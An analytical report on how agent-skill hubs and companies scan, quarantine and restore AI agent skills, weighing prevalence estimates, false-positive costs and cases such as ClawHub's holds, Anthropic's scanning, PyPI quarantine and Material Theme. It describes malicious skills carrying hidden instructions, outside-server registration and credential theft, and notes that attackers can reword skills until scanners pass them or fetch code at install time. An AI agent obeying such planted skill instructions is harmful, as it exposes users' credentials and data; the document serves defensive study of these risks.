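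Copies inflate some of the counts too. Fourteen of the 28 skills with hidden comments contained the same kind of line, which registers the agent with an outside server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name. This is sensible for measuring users' exposure, because each copy is another chance to install the skill, but misleading as a count of attackers or distinct attacks. One actor was responsible for 54% of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues labelled malicious.

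All these counts also leave out malicious skills that nobody flagged. Unit 42 found five on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the hub's scanners hadn't blocked. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 candidates that their sandbox had not confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were real attacks, which would be about 80 among all 4,130 such candidates. Another 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that hadn't fired within 60 seconds. It is unclear how many of those were meant to do harm, but if even one in ten were, the number of malicious skills would be more than three times the 157 confirmed. The sample came entirely from skills with suspicious patterns, and the 94,093 skills without any received no such review.

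For some decisions, the uncertainty about prevalence doesn't matter much. With skill-vetter's error rates and the illustrative costs used earlier, a hub should quarantine flagged skills and let the others through whether its prevalence is 0.10% or 0.33%. But a hub that used 18.5% as its own prevalence would estimate a 1.7% chance that a skill that passed the scan was malicious, so it would quarantine every skill.

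The figures can't show that one hub is safer than another or that the problem is growing, because a change of scanner, definition or reviewer could produce differences just as large. Koc and colleagues similarly decline to estimate prevalence from their data because, without human labels, they can measure only how much the detectors agree.

A proper estimate would need a random sample that included unflagged skills. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 skills would contain about 20 malicious ones, which would place the true rate roughly between 0.12% and 0.31%. Reviewing that sample would take 2,500 hours. A smaller sample of 3,000 unflagged skills would take 750 hours. If reviewers found nothing malicious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged skills were malicious, but a hub with 100,000 skills could still contain nearly 100 undetected malicious skills.

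The reviewers would also have to agree on what to count. Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers separately record details including a skill's declared purpose, where it sends data, how it handles passwords and whether it contains hidden instructions. Researchers with different definitions of "malicious" could then compute their own totals from the same reviews. The proposed reviews would concentrate on skills that scanners disagree about, so anyone estimating prevalence from the results would have to give those skills less weight.

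## How hubs, companies and local gateways hold and release skills

When a scanner flags a skill, the hub's operator decides whether people can still install it and how an honest author can get it restored. ClawHub publishes detailed rules for this, which changed several times during 2026.

### A skill's path through ClawHub

Under rules OpenClaw announced in February 2026, ClawHub packed each new skill into a ZIP file and computed its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If VirusTotal already had an analysis for that hash, ClawHub used it. Otherwise, it uploaded the package for VirusTotal's language model to analyze. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign and immediately blocked downloads of those judged malicious. It put a warning on the pages of suspicious skills but kept them available "for transparency".

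That last response left the skill open for anyone to install, and nobody had promised to review it, so it isn't quarantine. The practical reason for the leniency was the number of flagged skills. By the end of May, ClawHub's automated review had labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, according to Koc and colleagues. At 15 minutes each, one person working full time would need more than three years to read them.

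By then ClawScan, ClawHub's own language-model reviewer, had taken over the final decision from VirusTotal. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, in a May copy kept by another developer, describes VirusTotal's language-model verdicts as advisory. Only the hub's static rules could still block a skill immediately, and only for matches rated malicious. Under the September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, static findings can no longer block a skill on their own, and VirusTotal remains only as "malware telemetry". By November, OpenClaw had dropped VirusTotal from the list. The audit page now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's analysis.

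These changes make ClawHub less vulnerable to any single scanner's errors. But in May, VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that had a malicious verdict, and the documentation gives no figures for how well the new combination detects such skills.

ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, regardless of verdict, because AI-Infra-Guard can't yet inspect them. This affects honest authors too, but most can comply in a minute by deleting the compiled copy and keeping the source code.

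### Holds and appeals

ClawHub's moderation hold is closer to real quarantine. Under the May rules, when the static rules flagged a skill as malicious, ClawHub automatically put its publisher on hold. The hold hid all of the publisher's existing skills, and anything they published afterwards started out hidden.

This makes a false match much more harmful. Yang and colleagues' tests of the static rules couldn't rule out an FPR of 0.5%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a publisher with 50 benign skills would have a 22% chance of at least one false match, and so of losing all 50. The current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, are vaguer. Under them, "some severe findings or policy issues" can put a publisher or a single listing on hold.

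According to a copy of OpenClaw's staff guide, *clawhub moderation*, only an administrator can lift a hold on a publisher. Lifting it restores the skills that the hold had hidden and records the action in a log. Under the May rules, however, a skill stayed hidden if its own static scan still rated it malicious. An administrator could therefore accept that a match was false and restore every skill except the one that had triggered it.

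Authors' options have also changed. In February, an author who thought a flag was wrong could write to an email address. By May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* listed a command for requesting a new scan and said that authors might also be able to appeal by explaining what had changed or why the flag was incorrect. The November rules no longer mention the command. Under these rules, an author whose skill was found malicious should download the scan results, fix the listing, raise the version number and upload it again. People whose accounts ClawHub has banned or disabled have a separate appeal form.

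The current procedure suits an author whose skill has a real fault. If the flag was a mistake, the author has nothing to fix and may reword a harmless skill until the scanner passes it. An attacker can also use the scan results to reword a malicious skill until it passes.

The moderation page also sets no deadline for staff to decide on a hold, so an author can't tell a long quarantine from a permanent block. PyPI, the Python software index discussed below, at least publishes how long it takes to handle reports.

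ClawHub checks publishers every day for signs of abuse and automatically warns those who reach a threshold. If a publisher is still over the threshold after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. It excludes lower-confidence signals from this process.

### Hubs that leave the decision to users

The hub skills.sh displays audits by outside security companies. One audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026), passed a skill that checks an OpenClaw installation for security problems, but listed a finding under "data exfiltration" because the skill sends the names and versions of installed extensions to Tencent. Gen notes that the skill also comes from Tencent, that its documentation discloses the transfer and that users can turn it off. A user who reads the whole page learns why the data is sent, who receives it and how consent is handled, which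 is more than most scanners consider.

A flag on skills.sh is only a warning. Holzbauer and colleagues found skills listed there that Gen, Snyk or Socket had flagged, so flagging evidently didn't remove them. When the companies disagree about a skill, the user has to decide which to believe.

Users have even less information about a skill when nobody scans it. ClawHub had no scanner until February 2026, and many of Anthropic's customers still don't have one. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic scans skills only for its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Companies on the smaller Team plan can use the same marketplace, but Anthropic advises them to use skills from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly. Their administrators can see the names of skills that employees create, but not the files.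 Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code, where Microsoft scans every extension for free. When Microsoft blocks an extension, it also uninstalls it from users' machines, whereas quarantine on a hub leaves installed copies in place.

### Companies and local gateways

Anthropic introduced its Enterprise scanning in August 2026. Since October 2, it has been on by default for organisations that hadn't already chosen a setting. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude reviews the contents, usually within one or two minutes. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, a skill that fails can't be used unless an owner of the organisation or someone who manages its skill library selects "Allow anyway", an option that Anthropic is still rolling out. This approval covers one version of the skill, and they can revoke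 it later.

A failed scan blocks a skill, but an owner can override the block without anyone reviewing the skill. The owner works for the company whose agents would run it, and should know better than a hub how much damage a theft could do there. However, owners can also override a failed scan on a skill they uploaded themselves, so no second person has to look at it.

Anthropic also stores each result, so uploading the same files again returns the same verdict. This keeps attackers from resubmitting an unchanged skill until it passes by chance, but it also keeps honest authors from getting a new verdict on the same files. Anthropic advises authors to edit the skill to address what the scan flagged.

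Anthropic doesn't scan skills that an organisation already had when scanning was turned on. Scanning also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use a HIPAA configuration. These customers are likely to have unusually sensitive data. Anthropic doesn't scan skills that developers upload through its API either, and tells them to rely on a review checklist and pinned versions.

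Some companies build their own gateways. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the software company Workloft ran SkillSpector's static rules over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The rules produced 276 findings rated high or critical, not counting thousands from one rule that fired on bundled libraries. The company read all 276 and found no malware. Seven accurately described broad settings or old habits, and the other 269 were false alarms.

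Workloft nevertheless set up a gate that refuses any new skill with a high or critical finding. In a test, the gate stopped nine of ten malicious skills the company planted. A separate nightly scan reports only findings that nobody has reviewed, so staff don't have to clear the same false alarm every morning. This works for a company with about a hundred items to check. With a local gateway such as SkillGate, which can hold a skill on a developer's computer, the reviewer may be the person waiting to use the skill.

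### PyPI's quarantine

Programmers get most add-on software for Python from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which began quarantining projects in August 2024, about 18 months before ClawHub started scanning skills. Until then, administrators could do little about a reported project except delete it, which was almost impossible to undo. PyPI had one full-time security employee, so malware could stay available overnight or through a weekend. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes quarantine as a reversible step that an administrator can take from a phone.

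When PyPI quarantines a project, installation programs can no longer find it in the index they read, and its owner can't change it. The project's page stays online with a notice that PyPI administrators must review the project before restoring it. After the review, they either release the project or delete it.

By the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects. They released one and deleted the others. The released project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected this after the administrators got in touch.

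Someone had reported each of these projects before an administrator acted, and the administrators judged their own decisions, so the almost perfect result may overstate their precision. Scanner flags are much weaker evidence than those reports. At the 2.3% precision calculated earlier, about 137 of 140 quarantined skills would need to be released.

The PyPI figures also seem to conflict with the cost rule, which would immediately block a project that is 99% likely to be malicious. But the rule's upper threshold of 89.5% assumed that wrongly blocking a benign skill costs 20. Deleting a popular project by mistake would cost far more. If that cost were over about 280 and the other costs stayed the same, quarantine would be the better choice even at 99.3%, the share of PyPI's quarantined projects that ended in deletion.

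In 2024, PyPI was also considering automatic quarantine. One proposal required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user, so that a single hostile or mistaken report couldn't take down a project. Automatic quarantine was working by early 2026, when attackers added password-stealing code to new releases of two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timeline.

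| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Trusted reporters triggered the Telnyx quarantine without an administrator. That quarantine took longer than LiteLLM's, but two cases can't show which method is faster. In both cases, roughly half of the exposure time had passed before anyone reported a problem, so handling reports faster could shorten only the rest. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times.

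PyPI's quarantine applies to a whole project, so it also withdraws older, safe releases. Its designers knew this would disrupt existing users if an established project published one bad release, but they considered that too rare to justify a more complicated system. This happened with LiteLLM, which had 15 to 20 million installations a week.

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported handling 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, with the slowest taking four days. A skill hub that quarantined every skill a scanner flagged would have a much longer queue. Programmers created over 130,000 PyPI projects that year, and if nearly all were benign, a scanner with a false positive rate of 6.3% would wrongly flag about 8,200 of them.

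Since August 2025, installers and index mirrors have been able to read a project's quarantine status automatically (PyPI, 2025). *Project Status Markers*, the common standard in the Python Packaging User Guide, forbids an index from offering any files from a quarantined project. During the discussion of *PEP 792*, the proposal behind the standard, one commenter asked for the text to say that quarantine can be temporary, because readers might otherwise take it as a finding of malware. The standard still describes a quarantined project only as "generally unsafe for use", a description that an honest author has reason to object to.

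### When an approved skill changes

LiteLLM and Telnyx were trustworthy until someone stole the means to publish them, so both would have passed a check at first publication. Skills are open to the same attack. A skill's behavior can also change without a new release if it installs outside software or downloads instructions while running.

The ClawHub skill *Uplo Enterprise It* searches a company's IT records, and its contents match that purpose. ClawHub's audit still marked it "Review" because it runs an outside package without specifying a version and passes that package a secret key. If an attacker took over the package, its next update could steal the key without any change to the skill's own files. OpenClaw prohibits skills from running the latest version of a remote package if reviewers can't clearly check what will run.

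Regular re-scanning can catch some of these changes. Under the February rules, ClawHub re-scanned every active skill daily, so it could act if VirusTotal later flagged a file as malicious. However, re-scanning an unchanged skill won't reveal that a server the skill contacts has started sending different content.

Rescanning can also produce new false positives. If a language model rescanned a benign skill every day, with an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it each time, the skill would have a 31% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. Reusing the stored result for an unchanged file, as Anthropic does, avoids this but also preserves any mistake in the first scan.

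Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that repeated scans hadn't removed. At least one had passed ClawHub's audit. Another was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly described it in March, so ClawHub could have acted on it two months earlier without a better scanner. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

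Users can protect themselves by waiting to install new releases. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. This would have kept out the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to let those through separately. It protects only those who wait, and only if somebody examines the release in the meantime.

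### Fixed versions and SIGIL

A more direct safeguard is to keep using the version that someone approved. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* explains that in companies that require review, everyone stays on the approved version of a shared skill until a reviewer accepts the update. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker with a stolen account can't add one to an old, trusted version.

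A hash can prove that a skill's files haven't changed, which a version number alone can't do. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft recorded hashes for 60 skills, plugins and packages. A daily check takes about six seconds and sends an alert if any file has changed. It caught a single added line in a skill's instructions, which the company's existing configuration scan had missed. Staff must wait 14 days before reapproving a changed item, unless they give a written reason. The check works without determining whether a change is malicious, so harmless updates also trigger alerts.

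Hubs could provide the same protection, but the necessary file checks and signing have been slow to arrive. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a security notice from April, reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without checking that the downloaded files were intact. At the end of May, Koc and colleagues described cryptographic signing of ClawHub's skills as proposed but not yet implemented.

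Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose SIGIL, a system meant to ensure that the skill an agent loads is the one auditors approved. A developer submits a skill to a committee, whose members examine it independently and vote. If they approve it, SIGIL stores the skill or its hash in a registry that nobody can alter unnoticed, together with the audit report and the permissions the skill may use. Each time an agent needs the skill, a mandatory loader compares it with the registry's record. The loader passes the text to the model only if the two match, and then enforces the approved permissions.

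The team tested SIGIL with 1,079 skills from real sources. It stopped every attempt to alter an approved skill on the user's machine. Its reported success rate against attacks in which a publisher or registry changed a skill after its audit was 95.1%. Registry checks averaged between 52 and 158 milliseconds, depending on the registry type, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

However, the loader can't correct a bad audit. The committee's accuracy was 97.6%, an overall error rate of 2.4%, and its false-negative rate was 1.5%. If the false-negative rate is the share of malicious skills the committee missed, its false-positive rate must have been above 2.4%, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of those two rates. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, at most about 6% of the skills it rejected would be malicious.

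The voting rules could also discourage dissent. Auditors put down a deposit and can lose part of it if they vote against the consensus or if a later review overturns their vote. An auditor who alone thinks an unusual skill is harmless therefore risks money by saying so.

SIGIL also requires the AI provider to build in the loader, and its hash covers only what the registry recorded. Moltbook's heartbeat skill, which downloads new instructions every few hours, could match its approved hash each time even though the agent was following different instructions. The loader's permission check would block the download only if the auditors hadn't approved it.

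## Case reports and interviews: what wrongly held skills cost

The earlier calculations assumed that refusing a benign skill does 20 units of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration. Case reports can't provide a measured figure, but they show who is harmed and how. Most reports about skills come from interested parties, such as publishers who want a flag removed or companies that make scanners. The best-documented case concerns a colour scheme for a code editor.

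### Material Theme

Material Theme changes the colours of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. On February 26, 2025, Microsoft removed it and a companion set of icons from its marketplace, according to an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council. The company also banned their developer, Mattia Astorino, and uninstalled the theme from users' editors. SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed* reported that the theme had 3,927,094 installations and that Astorino's extensions had 13,177,186 in total.

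Outside researchers made the accusation in Koi's *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, which said the malicious code seemed to be in a dependency, outside software that the theme used. TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks* quotes Microsoft as saying that its own security researchers had confirmed the claim and "found additional suspicious code". Astorino answered that the theme had only an outdated component, used since 2016 to show release notes, and complained that Microsoft hadn't contacted him first. Neowin's *Senior Microsoft exec admits mistakenly removing VSCode extensions used by "millions"* attributes the mistake mainly to heavily obfuscated code in the two extensions.

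Microsoft restored the theme two weeks after the removal. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reported that Microsoft vice president Scott Hanselman publicly apologised to Astorino, writing that "False positives suck, and it hurts when it happens". Two teams of specialists had agreed on a wrong verdict, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because Microsoft's team had started from someone else's accusation.

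Astorino got the listing back, but reinstatement doesn't retract the warnings others have passed on. The UAE Cyber Security Council had told its readers that researchers had found malicious code in the extensions. Koi added a note on March 12 that the publisher was back, but the headline above it still called the theme malicious.

Users lost a colour scheme, which is a nuisance rather than a disaster. But if the removal cost one minute per installation, 3.9 million installations come to about 65,000 hours. (The true figure could be much lower, since one person may have several installations and no longer use some of them.)

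If Microsoft was nearly certain that the theme was malicious, the forced removal was reasonable, because a real thief could have done great damage on that many machines in two weeks. But asking the developer would have taken little effort. PyPI's administrators asked the developer of the one project they released from quarantine in 2024, which also contained obscured code. Microsoft could have stopped new installations while it waited for an answer, and decided what to do about existing copies afterwards.

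### Publishers of flagged skills

Publishers began complaining about ClawHub's scanner within days of its introduction. *fix* (superlowburn, 2026), a proposed change to ClawHub's code, describes rules that flagged any skill whose description or metadata mentioned words such as "token", "password" or "wallet". They flagged openbotauth, which needs a login token to give an agent a verifiable identity. In the same discussion, the publisher globalcaos reported that ClawHub had delisted four of its skills, including token-panel-ultimate, which tracks how many tokens an agent's language model has used. That skill's name alone could match the rule for "token".

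The proposal would have deleted the two broadest keyword rules and left the decision to a language model. That wouldn't have helped openbotauth. The day after superlowburn's proposal, ClawHub's own language-model reviewer also marked the skill suspicious, according to ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026). According to the reviewer, the skill "largely does what it says" but needed software it hadn't declared and gave no source or homepage. In late April, ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026) still showed a suspicious verdict for the same version, now because the skill sets up a proxy on the user's machine to intercept encrypted web traffic.

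That is a good reason to warn people. The keyword rule may have been bad and still, by chance, flagged a skill that deserved review, so a publisher's complaint about the rule, even if accurate, doesn't establish that the flag was a false positive.

The publisher of Clawsy, a companion app for Macs, tried to change its skill to satisfy the scanner. iret77 explains in *False positive* that version 0.9.33 contained installation scripts that edited OpenClaw's settings and restarted it. When ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious, the publisher moved the scripts to GitHub. iret77 described version 0.9.34 as "docs-only", but its instructions were to download a script from GitHub and run it immediately. The next version had just two Markdown files and still fetched the rest during installation.

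The user still runs much the same code, but the hub's scanner can no longer inspect it and the publisher can change it without releasing a new version. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites worked the same way. The flag pushed the author of an apparently honest skill to structure it more like a malicious one, and an auditor that cleared the new version for having no code would have rewarded the change. The publisher described the move openly and asked for a manual review, so it need not have acted in bad faith.

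None of these publishers says how many installs they lost because of a flag or how long they waited for a release. As a result, there is not even a rough estimate for skills of d, the cost of delay in the earlier formulas.

A ban harms a publisher more than a flag does. ClawHub's staff can reverse a ban and restore the hidden skills, but according to OpenClaw's staff guide, the account's revoked access tokens stay revoked. A publisher cleared of wrongdoing would still have to replace the tokens in any script that publishes updates automatically.

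### Users who can't install a tool

ClawSec is a set of security skills for OpenClaw from the company Prompt Security. In March 2026, a user who had installed the main suite tried to add two more skills from its catalogue. ClawHub blocked one, clawsec-scanner, as malware, and the installer's `--force` option couldn't override the block. ClawHub flagged the other, clawsec-clawhub-checker, as suspicious and required `--force` to install it. The user, opensaysmeclaw-afk, asked Prompt Security in *Skills in ClawSec catalog flagged as suspicious/malicious by ClawHub scanner* whether the block was a false positive or a real compromise.

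By then the user had already forced the installation of the second skill. They read its code only afterwards and found that it started other programs and edited files, which seemed consistent with its purpose. If the warning is right in such a case, the skill may do harm before anyone has read its code. ClawHub's command displayed advice to review the code first, but a user who wants a tool to work may well install it before reading the code, as this one did.

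It is unclear why ClawHub blocked the scanner, but the release notes offer one plausible reason. Prompt Security's *clawsec-scanner 0.0.2*, dated March 10, says that this version stopped simulating one kind of test and began executing other skills' hooks, which are scripts that run automatically on certain events. A scanner that executes untrusted code can trigger the attack it is looking for. That makes it risky in the sense used earlier, but nothing in the record suggests that its publisher meant harm.

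Other auditors were milder. According to skills.sh's *clawsec-scanner* (2026), the security company Socket warned on May 15 that the skill executed untrusted hooks, but called it "not confirmed malware". The same page shows that Gen had noticed this behaviour too, but had passed the skill as safe a minute earlier. Version 0.0.4 only reads the hooks, and according to Tessl's *clawsec-scanner*, Snyk rates it low-risk.

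| Version or date | Auditor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.2, March 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious, installation refused |
| May 15, 2026 | Gen | Safe |
| May 15, 2026 | Socket | Warning, medium severity |
| 0.0.4 | Snyk | Low risk |

ClawHub seems to have dropped its objection to the skill before the publisher removed the risky behaviour. Implexa's *ClawSec Scanner*, a copy of the skill in another catalogue, is version 0.0.3, lists ClawHub as its origin, and still executes hooks. If ClawHub did accept that version, its earlier "malicious" verdict is hard to defend, and Socket's warning fits the evidence better.

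A determined user could still get the scanner despite the block, because Prompt Security's release page offered it as a direct download, with instructions for verifying its signature. Anyone who downloaded it there would lose whatever protection ClawHub's later checks could offer.

A wrong block on a popular skill would affect many more people. In March 2026, Rotifer, a project that makes its own skill scanner, reported that ClawHub had withdrawn two of its three most downloaded skills from its download service. Both self-improving-agent (311,000 downloads) and agent-browser (170,900) carried a "suspicious" flag.

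This is weak evidence that a false positive caused the withdrawal of two popular skills. Rotifer didn't establish that either skill was benign. The flag probably wasn't the whole reason for the withdrawal, because 17 of the 50 most popular skills were flagged and the other 15 stayed available, as ClawHub's rules for suspicious skills specified. The download figures aren't very solid either. Rotifer says downloads of the top 50 nearly tripled in the week between its two scans, but elsewhere dates those scans two days apart.

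### Reviewers' time

The burden of false positives is easiest to measure for the people who review flags. In *AI Agent Skills*, Aguirre describes a scan in which the security company Safety checked 150 popular skills on ClawHub and 88 on skills.sh. The scanner flagged 67 of the 238, and the company confirmed none as malicious. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the flagged skills would take about 17 hours.

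Finding no malicious skills was likely from the start, because a set of 238 would contain none about two times in three at a prevalence of 0.16%, and popular skills may be safer than average. About 30 ClawHub skills initially triggered the credential-theft rules only because they sent a key to Maton, a legitimate service that connects agents to other companies' software. Aguirre reports that a language-model review of the flagged skills brought the false positive rate below 5%. At that rate, someone would have to read at most 11 of 238 benign skills, which would take under three hours.

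In September, before it built its gate, Workloft ran SkillSpector's static rules over 53 skills that its agents already used. Churchill (2026) reports in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that the scanner recommended against installing 15, nearly all of them official plugins from the vendors of the company's own tools, and advised caution with another 23. An automatic block would have removed the standard tools for writing skills, commands and hooks. Official plugins aren't necessarily safe, but Churchill's team read the findings and considered all 15 to be false alarms.

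Public registries handle a far larger volume. Before agent skills existed, researchers asked why PyPI had abandoned an experimental system of malware checks that it introduced in 2020. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* reports that they interviewed one PyPI administrator and one developer of the checks. The researchers concluded that false positives matter more to a registry than missed malware, which is the reverse of what many detector builders assume.

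Newman, one of the researchers, said in Dark Reading that a scanner would need a false-positive rate of around 0.01% to be useful, even if it missed some malicious packages as a result. At the time, PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week. The table shows how many false alarms different rates would produce if nearly all those releases were benign, assuming each alarm takes 15 minutes to review.

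| FPR | False alarms per week | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 200 | 50 hours |
| 6.3% (skill-vetter with Qwen3.6) | 1,260 | 315 hours |
| 15% | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 30% | 6,000 | 1,500 hours |

The last two rows show the range that *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, gives for existing detectors of malicious PyPI packages. Skill-vetter's rate is lower, but still 630 times what Newman asked for.

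A 0.01% limit on false positives is very demanding. At 0.16% prevalence, a scanner that met it would be right in about 89% of its flags even if it caught only half of all malicious skills. Two interviews at one registry aren't enough to show that every hub needs this limit. The tolerable rate surely depends on staffing, and PyPI had very few people to read alerts. A hub with a second automated review, like Safety's, can tolerate many more false positives from its first scanner, provided that few alerts reach a person.

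### Warnings that people stop heeding

A hub that shows a warning instead of holding a skill saves its reviewers time but takes up its users' attention. With 17 of the top 50 skills on ClawHub marked suspicious, a user who picked five of those 50 at random would see at least one warning 89% of the time. A user who heeded every warning would give up a third of the most popular skills.

Churchill predicts, from experience with older code scanners, that the team will learn that most findings are noise and eventually stop reading them. This is an opinion unsupported by any count of ignored warnings, though it agrees with the control-room evidence that Axelsson used. The ClawSec user who forced an installation is a single example of someone overriding a skill warning, and that user did read the code.

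If Churchill is right, false alarms make the hub's warnings less effective against real attacks. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a malicious ClawHub skill, omnicogg, that carried only a medium-severity "suspicious" warning. A user who had learned to click past that label on popular, harmless skills would have had little reason to stop at this one.

### The case for accepting many false alarms

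Some operators still prefer a scanner that raises many false alarms, because a hub can quickly restore a wrongly held skill, while a malicious skill that gets through can do irreversible damage. Two of the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Victims of such programs have to replace every exposed password and may never recover stolen cryptocurrency.

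Workloft ended up close to this view. In September, Churchill advised readers never to let a scanner block anything automatically. By November the company had its gate for high and critical findings, and Alfred and Bob calculated that it would stop 41 (38%) of the 107 harmless items they had scanned. They chose this rule over SkillSpector's default score, which would have passed four of their ten planted attacks, compared with one under the gate.

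The two positions are compatible, because a block by this gate means that "a human looks now", so the skill is quarantined with a reviewer waiting. Catching 90% of malicious skills and stopping 38% of benign ones multiplies the odds of malice by only about 2.3. At 0.16% prevalence, a stopped skill therefore has a 0.37% chance of being malicious, narrowly above the 0.3% at which holding it becomes worthwhile under the illustrative costs. That margin could easily vanish, since ten attacks that the company wrote itself are weak evidence of recall on real ones.

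The same 38% rate would be unmanageable on a large hub. It would hold about 38,000 of 99,840 benign skills, and a single reviewer spending 15 minutes on each would need nearly five years to clear them. Workloft can be suspicious of nearly everything because it has only about a hundred items to check.

The argument from irreversible harm is also weakened by the fact that false accusations aren't fully reversible either. Astorino got the extensions back in two weeks but couldn't undo the headlines. An operator who expects to be wrong often can limit this damage by describing a held skill as awaiting review and using the word "malicious" only for confirmed cases.
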